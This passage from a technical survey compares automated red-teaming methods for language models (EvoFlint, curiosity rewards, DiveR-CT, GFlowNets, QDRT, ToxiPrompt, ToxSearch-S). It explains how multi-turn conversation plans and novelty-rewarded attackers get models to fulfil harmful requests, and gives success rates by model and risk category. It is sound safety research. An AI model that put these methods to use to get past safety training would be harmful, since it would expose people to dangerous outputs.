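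RainbowPlus also reports results on HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests, using ten mutations per request. Here the success rate is the share of requests for which at least one version worked. Across 12 models, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that builds up a library of attack strategies. Nearly all of the difference comes from Llama 2 7B, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Over the other 11 models, RainbowPlus's average was about a third of a percentage point higher. It did much worse than AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4.1 Nano, with 6.0% against 20.5%. RainbowPlus took 1.45 hours per experiment, and AutoDAN-Turbo took 13.5.

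### EvoFlint: plans for whole conversations

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) changed both the unit of attack and the rule for keeping it. Many current models refuse a harmful request in a single message but comply over a longer conversation in which each message looks innocent. EvoFlint therefore stores plans that divide a conversation into phases. Each phase has a goal in plain words and a maximum number of turns, and an attacker model improvises the messages. The same plan can be reused for many harmful requests.

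To test a plan, the program applies it to a request and runs the conversation for up to ten turns, stopping early after three refusals in a row. GPT-4o judges every reply on a five-point scale. Each plan's two scores are the share of its trials that ended in a violation and the highest severity of any single reply. The second score gives plans credit for near misses, so a plan that drew one partly compliant reply ranks above a plan that drew only refusals, although both have a success rate of zero.

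New plans come from four operations. In about 35% of cases, a language model reads the full transcript of a stored plan's conversation, diagnoses what went wrong and revises the plan. In another 35%, it varies a plan freely without the transcript. It combines phases from two plans in 20% of cases and invents a plan from scratch in 10%. After each generation, a model also reads that generation's conversations and records one to three observations about the target in a shared memory. The program uses them to write new plans and keeps the observations that preceded an improvement. Unlike Ruby Teaming's critiques, which stay within a cell, these observations are shared across all lines of descent. Sharing them may save queries, but it could also push all the plans towards the same approach.

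### Admission and eviction

EvoFlint's grid has six cells, one for each risk category in its test set, and no axis for attack style. Qiao and colleagues argue that conversation styles do not divide neatly into a fixed list. Within each cell, they use novelty search with local competition, measuring distance between embeddings of the plans' written descriptions.

Each plan gets a novelty score and a local rank. The novelty score is the plan's average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the cell, and the local rank is its position among those neighbours on the two attack scores. A new plan is added to the cell unless an existing plan is at least as good on both novelty and local rank and better on one. If the cell then holds more than 15 plans, the one with the worst combined rank is removed.

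An invented example shows how strict this is. For simplicity, each plan has one attack score and competes only with its nearest neighbour.

| Plan | Attack score | Distance to nearest neighbour | Local rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stored) | 0.8 | 0.9, from B | 1st |
| B (stored) | 0.6 | 0.8, from C | 1st |
| C (stored) | 0.4 | 0.8, from B | 2nd |
| Improved copy of A (new) | 0.9 | 0.1, from A | 1st |
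| Unrelated plan (new) | 0.3 | 0.95, from C | 2nd |

The improved copy of A has the highest attack score in the table but does not enter the cell, because plan B has the same local rank and is much further from its nearest neighbour. The unrelated plan is the weakest in the table but gets in, because no stored plan is as far from its nearest neighbour. Qiao and colleagues intend something like this, and write that a tenth near-copy of a dominant plan should not survive however high its score. The drawback is that the search may reject refinements of its best plans.

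The rule may have been stricter in practice than they planned. The archive built against GPT-4o ended with 39 plans, between four and ten in each cell, well below the limit of 15 per cell. If plans leave a cell only through eviction, none were evicted in that run, and admission alone kept the archive varied.

### Starting from known attacks

Ruby Teaming and RainbowPlus start from public collections of harmful questions. EvoFlint starts from plans that a language model writes to cover published attack methods, including conversations that escalate gradually (as in the attack program Crescendo), dialogues with an invented character (as in ActorAttack) and chains of Socratic questions.

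Qiao and colleagues say that without these seeds the search spends its first several generations rediscovering basic attacks. Their runs lasted only five generations, so this would have taken up most of each run. Seeds should also help with novelty, because a plan that reinvents a known pattern will usually be close to that pattern's seed and score low, whereas with an empty archive it would count as new.

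However, seeding makes the results harder to interpret. EvoFlint starts with versions of ideas from Crescendo and ActorAttack, two of the programs it is compared with in the tests. Qiao and colleagues report no run without seeds and no success rate for the seeds alone, so it is unclear how much the evolution added.

### EvoFlint's results

With 15 new plans per cell in each of five generations, a full search tests 450 plans. Each has three trials, which makes 1,350 conversations and up to 13,500 replies from the target. The final test used 159 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the percentage of requests that each program got the target to fulfil:

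| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3 | 76.1 | 41.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7 | 17.4 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 44.0 | 29.9 | 26.9 |

X-Teaming, the strongest competitor, writes a new plan for every request. All four programs used the same attacker model, which removes one possible source of unfairness, but others remain. X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 requests against Claude when the evaluation ended, and Crescendo and ActorAttack faced a related Qwen model instead of Qwen3-32B. Each competitor ran with its standard settings, so the number of attempts differed. EvoFlint had already tried attacks on the target during its search, and Qiao and colleagues do not say whether that search used the same 159 requests. The per-category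 results come from applying a cell's plans to the requests in that category, so a request could face several plans, each raising the chance of at least one success.

They attribute the gap to reusing and recombining plans in the archive. They say the gap is widest on the hardest targets, but in percentage points it is narrowest on Claude (15.6), the hardest of the four, and widest on GPT-5.4 (42.3). They report no runs that remove the novelty rule, the shared memory or the seeds. They also set out to test whether the conversations varied in wording and structure, but they describe examples from the archive instead of giving a diversity score. One stored plan's name ends in "v4", which suggests that at least some entries are successive versions of one idea.

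The success rates by risk category are perhaps more useful to a developer than the average. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search succeeded for 91% of cybercrime requests, 9% of requests about other illegal activity and none about chemical or biological weapons. GPT-5.4 was most vulnerable on cybercrime (88%) and misinformation (85%). GPT-4o judged both the search and the final test, so its mistakes could affect these figures at both stages. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try another judge.

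Reinforce Labs, the company behind EvoFlint, published a small comparison on its website, with results labelled by people. It reports that EvoFlint's attacks succeeded in 80% of 20 conversations about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 25% for GOAT, an earlier multi-turn program. For self-harm, the rates were 55% and 25%, or 11 conversations and five, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence because the company sells help with such testing and does not name the target model.

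### What happens to a near-copy

The three designs treat duplicates differently. Suppose a cell already holds an attack that works well, and the search produces a near-copy of it or a weaker attack based on another idea:

| System | Near-copy with a lower score | Near-copy with a higher score | Weaker attack, different idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby Teaming | Discarded | Replaces the original | Discarded |
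| RainbowPlus | Kept if above 0.6 | Kept alongside the original | Kept if above 0.6 |
| EvoFlint | Ranked down, usually rejected | Often rejected despite its score | Admitted if far enough from the rest |

Ruby Teaming stores only one prompt in each cell, which keeps out duplicates but also prompts with different ideas.

RainbowPlus admits duplicates, which affect the search as well as the count. It picks parents at random from all stored prompts, so an attack with 50 near-copies in the archive is about 50 times as likely to supply the next parent as an attack stored once. The destination cell changes each time, but the new prompt may keep much of its parent's approach.

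EvoFlint gives a lower rank to the duplicates it detects. It compares the descriptions of plans, not the conversations they produce, so an old plan with a sufficiently new description would count as novel.

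## Reinforcement-learning attackers rewarded for novelty

The grid methods store prompts and use an unchanged language model to rewrite them. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker itself, so that it can later write new attacks without further search. If the attacker collapses onto one attack during training, it keeps producing that attack afterwards. The drift penalty that Perez and colleagues used keeps no record of what the attacker has written. Later methods record its prompts and reward it for writing new ones that differ from them. The record works as a novelty archive that reduces the reward for repeats instead of banning them.

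### The curiosity reward

Hong and colleagues took the idea from research on exploration, in which a learning program earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. For a prompt x and the target's reply y, the attacker's reward is:

reward = R(y) − β × drift − λ_E × log π(x) + λ_1 × B_words(x) + λ_2 × B_meaning(x)

B_words(x) = −Σ self-BLEU_n(x), for runs of n words

B_meaning(x) = −(average of cos(e_x, e_x′) over all earlier prompts x′)

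R(y) is the judge's probability that the reply is toxic, and drift is the same Kullback–Leibler penalty as before. π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, so the third term, an entropy bonus, rewards unlikely prompts. The two B terms compare x with every prompt the attacker has written during training, whether or not it worked. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001, λ_E to 0.01 and both novelty weights to 1.

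With these weights, an unusual prompt that fails can receive a higher reward than a familiar one that succeeds. Suppose one prompt draws a reply with a toxicity score of 0.9 and has an average similarity of 0.8 to the archive, while another draws a reply scored 0.3 and has an average similarity of 0.1. Counting only toxicity and similarity in meaning, the first prompt's reward is 0.1 and the second's is 0.2, although only the first succeeded. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning to keep them from dominating, and that the right values may depend on the model and the task.

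Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty terms depend on a memory of earlier prompts. An attacker that picks at random among 20 very different prompts is unpredictable, but it may never write a new one. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus slightly increased the spread of embeddings but did not make the wording more varied. The word-overlap term improved both. Using all the terms together gave the most variety, with about the same attack success as the other combinations.

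### Success with and without curiosity

The attacker in these experiments was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added words to the opening of a film review, and the target continued the text. The curiosity reward produced much more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning, with about the same share of toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the reward increased both variety and success. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts were harder to find in that task, so the attacker gained more from exploring.

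They also tried two simpler ways to get variety. A larger drift penalty increased variety but reduced attack success, and more random sampling increased variety by less than the curiosity reward did. In this comparison, rewarding novelty did not reduce attack success, at least against small targets with little or no safety training.

Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2-chat 7B, a safety-trained model for which Meta had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. This result is weaker than it looks, because the classifier wrongly labelled some of the replies as toxic. The four examples in the main text are harmless questions with polite, confused answers. The classifier gives a 51% chance of being toxic to a reply that denies college football is a real sport, and 94% to one about becoming a doctor. An attacker that explores widely has more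 chances to find such errors.

### Why novelty against the whole history fades

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao et al., AAAI 2025) identifies a flaw in the meaning term. The term averages over every earlier prompt, so each new prompt changes the average less as the archive grows. Late in training, the attacker can therefore repeat an unusual prompt many times before its reward falls noticeably.

Suppose an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to everything in the archive. If the archive holds 100 prompts, adding ten copies of the unusual one raises its average similarity to 0.18. If the archive holds 100,000 prompts, adding 1,000 copies raises it only to 0.109. The main experiments in *DiveR-CT* generated 512,000 prompts per run, so the archive was very large for most of the training.

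As in novelty search, the remedy is to average B_meaning over only the k nearest earlier prompts. With k = 16, the value used in the main experiments, 16 copies of a prompt are enough to push this term to its minimum of −1, however large the archive is. The word-overlap term never had this problem, because BLEU uses the best match for each run of words, and one earlier copy supplies it. Under the original reward, an attacker late in training may therefore still have to change the wording of its prompts but have little reason to change their meaning.

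Charts of the average embedding at each training step fit this explanation. The curiosity-driven attackers moved mostly in one direction, while those trained with nearest neighbours covered the embedding space more evenly.

### Success as a constraint

The other change in *DiveR-CT* concerns the reward for success. A tester has little reason to prefer a reply that the judge scores 0.96 to one that it scores 0.83, especially as the judge makes mistakes, but an attacker paid for the score will pursue the difference. *DiveR-CT* therefore asks for the most varied attacks whose average unsafe score reaches a chosen threshold t:

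reward = novelty terms + λ × (unsafe score − t)

During training, the weight λ automatically rises while the average score is below t and falls towards zero while the average is above it. When λ is near zero, more harmful replies add almost nothing to the attacker's reward, so it is rewarded mainly for novelty. A second constraint of the same form limits gibberish. The threshold applies to the average, so individual prompts may still score below t.

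In practice the average score swings back and forth across the threshold. These swings are less serious here than they would be in a system that had to stay safe at every step, because the useful product is the collection of attacks rather than the final attacker. *DiveR-CT* suggests that the swings act as small resets, after which the attacker returns to successful attacks on new topics.

### Comparisons at equal success

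Comparing the variety of two attackers is difficult if one succeeds more often. *DiveR-CT* handles this by adjusting the methods until their success rates roughly match. The target in the table is a small instruction-following model based on GPT-2. The success rate is the share of all generated prompts whose replies the judge scored above 0.5. Higher is more varied in the last two columns, and each figure is an average of three runs:

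| Method | Success rate | 1 − self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without novelty | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
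| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Adding a novelty reward made the largest difference. It lowered attack success by less than two percentage points and turned a set of near-copies into a varied one. Further gains in variety came with larger drops in success. Lowering the DiveR-CT threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced success by 18 points for a moderate gain in variety of wording, and lowering it to 0.5 reduced success by another 20 points for very little additional variety.

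DiveR-CT is ahead of curiosity at every level on both measures, but its lead in embedding distance is small and, at the highest success level, within the standard errors. On another measure, the share of distinct three-word sequences, curiosity is slightly ahead at the middle level (0.67 against 0.65).

Tests of the separate parts suggest that each remedy helped a little. Adding the nearest-neighbour term to the curiosity reward raised the mean embedding distance from 0.36 to 0.39 at a similar success rate, and the full method reached 0.40. Returning DiveR-CT to the whole-history average raised the mean distance from the standard version's 0.39 to 0.41 but reduced variety on the other three measures. Outliers can raise the mean distance, so it is a poor test of whether novelty has faded.

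The constraint also makes success easier to control. Lowering the curiosity method's success weight from 0.4 to 0.3 cut its success rate by 25 points, whereas DiveR-CT finished within about three points of each threshold. With its default weights, the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and DiveR-CT had both more success and more variety on these targets. When success is rare and novelty is easy, a fixed weight does little to push the attacker toward success, but DiveR-CT raises λ until the attacker meets its threshold. Some of the published examples are again refusals that the judge scored as unsafe, including one from Llama 3 with a score of 83%.

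To check for errors of this kind, *DiveR-CT* rescored the attacks from the main experiments with a classifier not used in training. The attacker trained without a novelty reward was considerably less successful under the new classifier. DiveR-CT held up better than the curiosity method at every level, which supports the decision to stop rewarding ever-higher scores.

### Training a model on the varied attacks

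The Rainbow Teaming experiments did not settle whether more varied attacks make better training data. *DiveR-CT* tests this more directly. For each method, the researchers took the prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and paired each with a refusal chosen at random from a list of 50. They then retrained the GPT-2 target on a mix of these pairs and ordinary instruction data, with two ordinary examples for each refusal.

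On three public sets of harmful requests, the models trained on DiveR-CT attacks were the most resistant, followed by those trained on curiosity-driven attacks and then those trained on plain reinforcement-learning attacks. The training did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability. The comparison between DiveR-CT and curiosity-driven attacks is the most informative, because both methods had succeeded about 69% of the time and differed mainly in variety. It supports the view that varied attacks make better training data, although the evidence comes from one small model and the two sets of attacks may have differed in other ways.

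### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker can also avoid collapse without an explicit novelty reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained it as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.3, the attacker should write the first three times as often as the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning would tend towards writing only the first. The reward and the training loss are:

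R(x) = toxicity(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

loss = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Toxicity here is the geometric mean of the judge's scores over several replies. The second factor favours natural text because p_ref(x) is the probability that the original language model would write x. The attacker being trained writes x with probability p(x), and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, p(x) equals R(x) ÷ Z, so the attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward.

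The constant β controls how strongly the attacker favours its best prompts. At β = 1, it favours a prompt with a toxicity score of 0.9 over one with a score of 0.3 by three to one. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 59,000 to one, and the method behaves almost like ordinary maximisation. Lee and colleagues found β and γ hard to balance, so they added a second stage. They collect every prompt that passed minimum levels of toxicity and naturalness, then train the original language model to imitate all of them equally. The second stage takes less than 5% of the total training time.

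The proportional rule applies to each prompt separately, even when prompts share an idea. If 50 wordings of one attack and one wording of another all have the same reward, the first attack receives 50 of every 51 samples. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, the method's store of past prompts rejects candidates too close to existing entries in wording or embedding. This controls which old prompts the attacker trains on again, but does not directly stop it from writing more variants.

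*DiveR-CT* criticizes the method for needing a starting collection of 3,003 toxic prompts and for giving the attacker little incentive to look for kinds of attack missing from it. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) add that such attackers are notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, and that unreliable rewards make the collapse worse. They remove Z by training on pairs of prompts, because the ratio of two prompts' probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards whatever the value of Z.

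In their own tests, Lee and colleagues found that their attacks were more varied and more effective than those of earlier methods. Models they trained to refuse these attacks also resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods. Two later teams re-ran the method to compare it with their own, and their figures appear below.

### Goals first, then styles

Embeddings reflect both a prompt's topic and its attack method, so an attacker that has learned to request jokes about lawyers through role play can earn novelty rewards by using the same role play to request jokes about judges, dentists and plumbers.

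Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), separate variety in goals from variety in style. A language model first generates a wide range of goals, each with its own criterion for success. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to pursue a given goal over several attempts, rewarding it both for succeeding and for differing in style from its earlier attempts. In the joke example, the list of goals would supply the professions, and the attacker would earn the novelty reward only by finding another way to ask. Beutel and colleagues report that their attacks were effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

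### Several attackers over a grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), released in 2025 and later revised, replaces distance between texts with named categories. It argues that prompts with distant embeddings are not necessarily different attacks. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and it trains four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. At each step, an attacker receives a risk category c and a style s, and its reward is the average over replies of:

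P(reply falls under c) × P(prompt has style s) × P(reply is unsafe)

If these three values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the reward is only 0.07, because the attack worked but used the wrong style. Rainbow Teaming lacked this check. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it produces most often. The attackers also train on past prompts from a MAP-Elites archive that holds several prompts per cell.

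The researchers compared QDRT with plain reinforcement learning and with Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet, using the same number of evaluations and five runs for each. The table gives the share of cells filled and, after the comma, the average unsafe score of the best prompt in each filled cell, which follows from the reported QD-scores:

| Target | Plain reinforcement learning | GFlowNet | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
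| Llama 3.1 8B | 58%, 0.72 | 74%, 0.70 | 96%, 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58%, 0.72 | 75%, 0.67 | 98%, 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68%, 0.78 | 80%, 0.82 | 98%, 0.86 |

QDRT filled far more cells on every target. The average quality of the filled cells hardly changed on Llama, fell on Gemma and rose on Qwen. The fall on Gemma may have occurred because the extra cells are harder to fill well, rather than because QDRT found weaker attacks of the same types. These figures describe the best attack of each type and do not show how often an ordinary attempt succeeded.

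The test favours QDRT because its attackers trained on the same categories that the researchers used for scoring, while the other two methods' attackers did not. When a different model relabelled the styles, QDRT still led, with a QD-score of 96 on Llama against 72 for the GFlowNet. But the list of styles stayed the same, so this checks for labelling errors, not for the effect of the choice of categories.

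Much of the gain may come from telling the attacker which category to aim for. On Qwen, an attacker trained only to imitate labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, matched the GFlowNet. The number of attackers mattered less. On Gemma, the QD-score was 91 with two attackers, 94 with four and 100 with eight.

### ToxiPrompt: variety first, toxicity second

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) splits training into two stages. In the first, the attacker is rewarded only for novelty, which combines embedding distance with variety of wording, and a separate model then paraphrases the best candidates. In the second, the attacker continues from these prompts and is rewarded for both toxicity and novelty. A drift penalty keeps it close to the first-stage attacker and weakens as training goes on.

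ToxiPrompt measures novelty only within the current batch, which is eight prompts by default. An attacker could therefore return to an idea from an earlier batch without lowering its measured novelty, provided that the rest of the current batch was different. ToxiPrompt takes less account of earlier prompts than the curiosity method does.

Lee and Lee choose among versions of the attacker by the harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity, which is low if either is low. They use the same kind of average to compare methods:

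harmonic mean = 2 × D × T ÷ (D + T)

For the final comparison, D is 1 minus self-BLEU, and T is the toxicity score from the Perspective API. Their competitors include GBRT, which uses gradients to make prompts more effective, and CALM, which extends the curiosity method with a different novelty reward. The target was Llama 3.2 1B:

| Method | 1 − self-BLEU | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
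| Curiosity | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GBRT | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| GFlowNet | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CALM | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

ToxiPrompt leads on both toxicity and variety, so this comparison shows no trade-off between them. But about three-quarters of its lead over CALM in the harmonic mean is due to more varied wording, and its toxicity score is only 0.04 higher. The toxicity score uses the worst of several replies to each prompt, so a prompt that works occasionally can score as well as one that works every time. When three people rated 20 of the most harmful exchanges from each method, ToxiPrompt averaged 0.85 for harmfulness and CALM 0.52. These ratings are better evidence of harm than the automatic score, but they cover only each method's strongest results.

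The curiosity method does much worse here than in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Unsuitable weights are a likely cause, because the target had more safety training than most of theirs and *DiveR-CT* reports a similar drop against such targets. Researchers may also tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own.

### New wording without new attacks

A novelty reward can encourage nonsense. Random letters share no phrases with earlier prompts, and an entropy bonus also rewards unpredictable text. An attacker can also exploit the reward more subtly by running words together. "Lawyerjoke" counts as a new word even if the archive is full of jokes about lawyers, so a word-overlap term rewards it.

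To discourage gibberish prompts in the instruction-following tests, Hong and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt was gibberish and subtracted it from the reward. They report that most of the resulting prompts were not gibberish. *DiveR-CT* uses the same penalty as a constraint, which gave slightly more variety than minimising gibberish as far as possible. Yet its published samples from both methods include words hyphenated or run together and requests that make little sense, so the classifier evidently missed some text that a person would call garbled.

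Other methods use a language model's estimate of how likely a prompt is. Lee and colleagues include this probability, p_ref, in the reward partly because simple filters can block unnatural prompts. But well-written prompts can also have low probabilities. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts with nearly equal toxicity whose log-probabilities range from −26 to −88, so the reward strongly favours one of them for reasons unrelated to attack success. Kwon and colleagues add a "fluency stabilizer" to stop the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

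ToxiPrompt has no separate gibberish penalty and relies on its paraphrasing model and the drift penalty to keep prompts coherent. Its prompts have a distinct-2 score of 0.95, meaning that the number of different two-word sequences is about 95% of the total. This is very high for ordinary English, in which pairs such as "of the" recur often. Some published examples mix English with other languages, so part of the measured variety may come from unusual text rather than new ways of attacking.

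A gibberish penalty strong enough to remove all garbled prompts could also stop the attacker from finding weaknesses that real users would expose by writing carelessly or in dialect. The classifier that Hong and colleagues used counts ungrammatical text as mild gibberish, but misspellings and uncommon dialects are two of the attack styles in the Rainbow Teaming and QDRT grids.

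## ToxSearch-S: groups of similar prompts evolved in parallel

ToxSearch-S sorts prompts into groups, called species, as the search finds them, and breeds new prompts from each species separately. Unlike the grid methods, it needs no categories chosen in advance. Shelar and Desell argue that this approach lets a search discover new kinds of harm. The program extends ToxSearch and keeps its methods of writing and scoring prompts, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the effect of adding species.

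### Speciation in NEAT

The idea comes from NEAT, a program that evolves both the structure of small neural networks and the strength of their connections. Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced it in 2002 in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. A new connection usually makes a network perform worse at first, because the search needs several generations to adjust it. If every network competes with every other, the altered one dies out before the change can improve it. NEAT therefore groups networks with similar structures into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species.

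Weak early versions of an attack face the same risk, like idea C in the earlier example of twelve wordings.

NEAT measures the distance between two networks as follows:

δ = c₁E ÷ N + c₂D ÷ N + c₃W

E and D count the genes that only one of the two networks has. E counts those newer than any gene in the other network, and D counts the rest. N is the number of genes in the larger network, and W is the average difference in strength between the connections they share. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ weight the terms. Each species has a representative chosen at random from its members in the previous generation. A network joins the first species whose representative is close enough, or starts a new species if no representative is.

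NEAT also uses fitness sharing to limit the size of each species. It divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, then gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' adjusted scores. That sum equals the species' average fitness, so a species of 50 networks averaging 0.6 gets no more offspring than a species of five with the same average. A species whose best score has not improved for 15 generations stops reproducing. Stanley and Miikkulainen removed NEAT's main components one at a time and found that it needed all of them, including speciation.

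### How ToxSearch-S sorts prompts

Prompts have no genes to compare, so ToxSearch-S combines the meaning of the prompts with the target's replies:

distance(x, y) = 0.7 × (1 − cos(e_x, e_y)) ÷ 2 + 0.3 × reply distance

The reply distance compares the eight scores that the Perspective API gives each reply, as described earlier. Both parts run from 0 to 1. The fittest prompt in each species is its leader, and the other members have to stay close to it. After testing a batch of new prompts, the program does the following:

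1. Take the new prompts in order of fitness, starting with the highest, and measure each one's distance from every leader.
2. If the nearest leader is less than 0.25 away, add the prompt to that species. If the prompt scores higher than the leader, make it the new leader.
3. Put every other prompt in a reserve.
4. Group the prompts in the reserve by the same rule, and turn any group of at least five into a new species.
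5. Merge species whose leaders are less than 0.25 apart.
6. If a species has more than 25 members, remove the weakest from breeding. If a change of leader has left some members 0.25 or more away, move them to the reserve.
7. Freeze any species that has supplied parents for seven generations without improving its best score. It stays in the collection but supplies no more parents while other species are available.

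The reserve keeps unusual prompts so that similar ones have time to appear. It holds up to 500 prompts, and when it overflows, the program favours those that are more toxic or further from the existing leaders. A refused prompt remains eligible, but the program reduces its fitness by 15%.

Parents normally come from the same species. If average fitness is falling, the program concentrates on the best species, and if the best score has stopped rising, it combines prompts from different species.

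A near-copy of a successful attack usually joins the same species as the original, where it can push out only that species' weakest members. Fifty rewordings of one attack therefore cannot remove an unrelated attack from the population. But the program queries the target with all fifty before sorting them into species, so speciation saves queries only indirectly, through the choice of parents.

### How broad a species is

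The threshold of 0.25 allows quite different prompts into one species. If two replies have identical scores, their prompts can be up to 0.71 apart in embedding distance, before the formula halves it. The limit is lower when the scores differ. For example, it drops to 0.41 if one reply scores 0 on all eight attributes and the other scores 0.5 on four of them.

Replies to the starting prompts rarely differed that much. Shelar and Desell measured the distance between every pair of their 100 starting questions. Before weighting, the median distance was 0.022 for the replies and 0.434 for the prompt embeddings. After weighting, the replies contribute about 0.007 to a typical total of 0.311, or roughly 2%. At least at the start of a search, species therefore depend almost entirely on what the prompts mean rather than on how the target replies.

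Shelar and Desell justify the weights by sorting the starting questions with six different settings. With embeddings alone, no group reached five members, so all 100 questions stayed in the reserve. The chosen weights gave seven species and left 56 questions in the reserve. With equal weights, 80% of all pairs were within the threshold, which they considered too many. They say the reply scores help by separating nearly identical prompts.

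Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for most of the change. Reply distances are close to zero, so moving weight from embeddings to replies shrinks nearly every distance, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. Using embeddings alone, with a threshold of about 0.35, would probably have produced similar species. The reply scores may matter more later in the search, once replies differ in toxicity.

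### The first study: a large lead

In January 2026, Shelar compared ToxSearch with and without species. Each version ran five times for 50 generations, starting from the same 100 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the prompts and served as the target.

The most toxic reply in any run with species scored 0.73, compared with 0.47 without them. The median score of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The 95th percentile barely changed, at 0.30 with species and 0.31 without, so the whole advantage came from a few extreme results.

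Runs that used species ended with 12 to 28 of them, with an average of 21. Leaders of different species were about 1.9 times as far apart as prompts in the same species. The prompts also covered more topics than those from plain ToxSearch. On these figures, keeping the search varied made it more effective.

Shelar also writes that the search with species reached "the absolute maximum toxicity score of 1.0", which contradicts the peak of 0.73. Both figures remain in the version that Shelar published at a conference in July 2026. The 1.0 appears in a description of a cumulative chart, whose vertical axis always ends at 1.0, so it may be a misreading. The correct figure is probably 0.73, which appears in both the abstract and the conclusion.

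Even 0.73 is weak evidence, because it is the highest score from five runs. ToxSearch tests each prompt only once, and the target chooses its words partly at random, so one unusually high-scoring reply can determine the peak. Plain ToxSearch can also score above 0.47. Shelar and Desell found a prompt that scored 0.60 in ten earlier runs with a heavily compressed copy of the same model. The ten best prompts are somewhat better evidence than the peak, but they could all be versions of one attack from one run.

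### The June 2026 comparison

Shelar and Desell then ran a stricter test, running each program seven times and comparing the scores after 1,000 evaluations. They added the grid-based RainbowPlus and gave it the same starting questions and the same toxicity score to increase.

The table compares ToxSearch-S with each competitor. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two programs were equivalent, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Shelar and Desell treat a difference as reliable when its p-value is below 0.05.

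| Measure | Against ToxSearch | Against RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity in a run | Lower, not reliably (p = 0.19) | Lower, not reliably (p = 0.17) |
| Best score so far, added up over the run | Lower (p = 0.035) | Lower (p = 0.033) |
| Mean embedding distance, top 50 prompts | Higher, not reliably (p = 0.13) | Lower (p = 0.002) |
| Number of clusters, top 50 prompts | Higher, not reliably (p = 0.14) | Higher (p = 0.046) |

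ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak of the three programs, and RainbowPlus had the highest. With only seven runs each, the differences could be due to chance, but the runs did not reproduce the January result. ToxSearch reached the higher peak in about 38 of the 49 possible pairings of a ToxSearch run with a ToxSearch-S run.

The second row measures how early a search finds its strong attacks, by summing the best score so far over all evaluations. If two searches start with a best score of 0.3 and peak at 0.6, one after 200 evaluations and the other after 900, their totals over 1,000 evaluations are 540 and 330. A tester who stopped at 500 evaluations would have a much better attack from the first search. Shelar and Desell describe the lower total for ToxSearch-S as less cumulative search pressure. In practice, a tester using it would have weaker attacks for the same number of queries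 during much of the run.

The two measures of variety rank the programs differently. Every RainbowPlus run had a wider embedding spread than any run of the other two programs, but ToxSearch-S had more clusters. Because the cluster count leaves out isolated prompts, the higher count shows that ToxSearch-S found several families of prompts, but also that it found each family several times.

The top 50 may also include many weak attacks. Fifty prompts are 5% of the budget, and in January the 95th percentile score was about 0.30. If the June scores were similar, the weakest prompts in each set scored around half the 0.6 that RainbowPlus normally requires to store a prompt. Some of the measured variety may therefore come from prompts that barely worked.

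The comparison with plain ToxSearch is the best test of speciation itself, because the two programs use the same model and the same ways of rewriting prompts. Speciation made progress slower. Both measures of variety were higher with speciation, but neither difference was reliable. The evidence that speciation slows progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases variety, at least at this budget.

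### Why the lead may have disappeared

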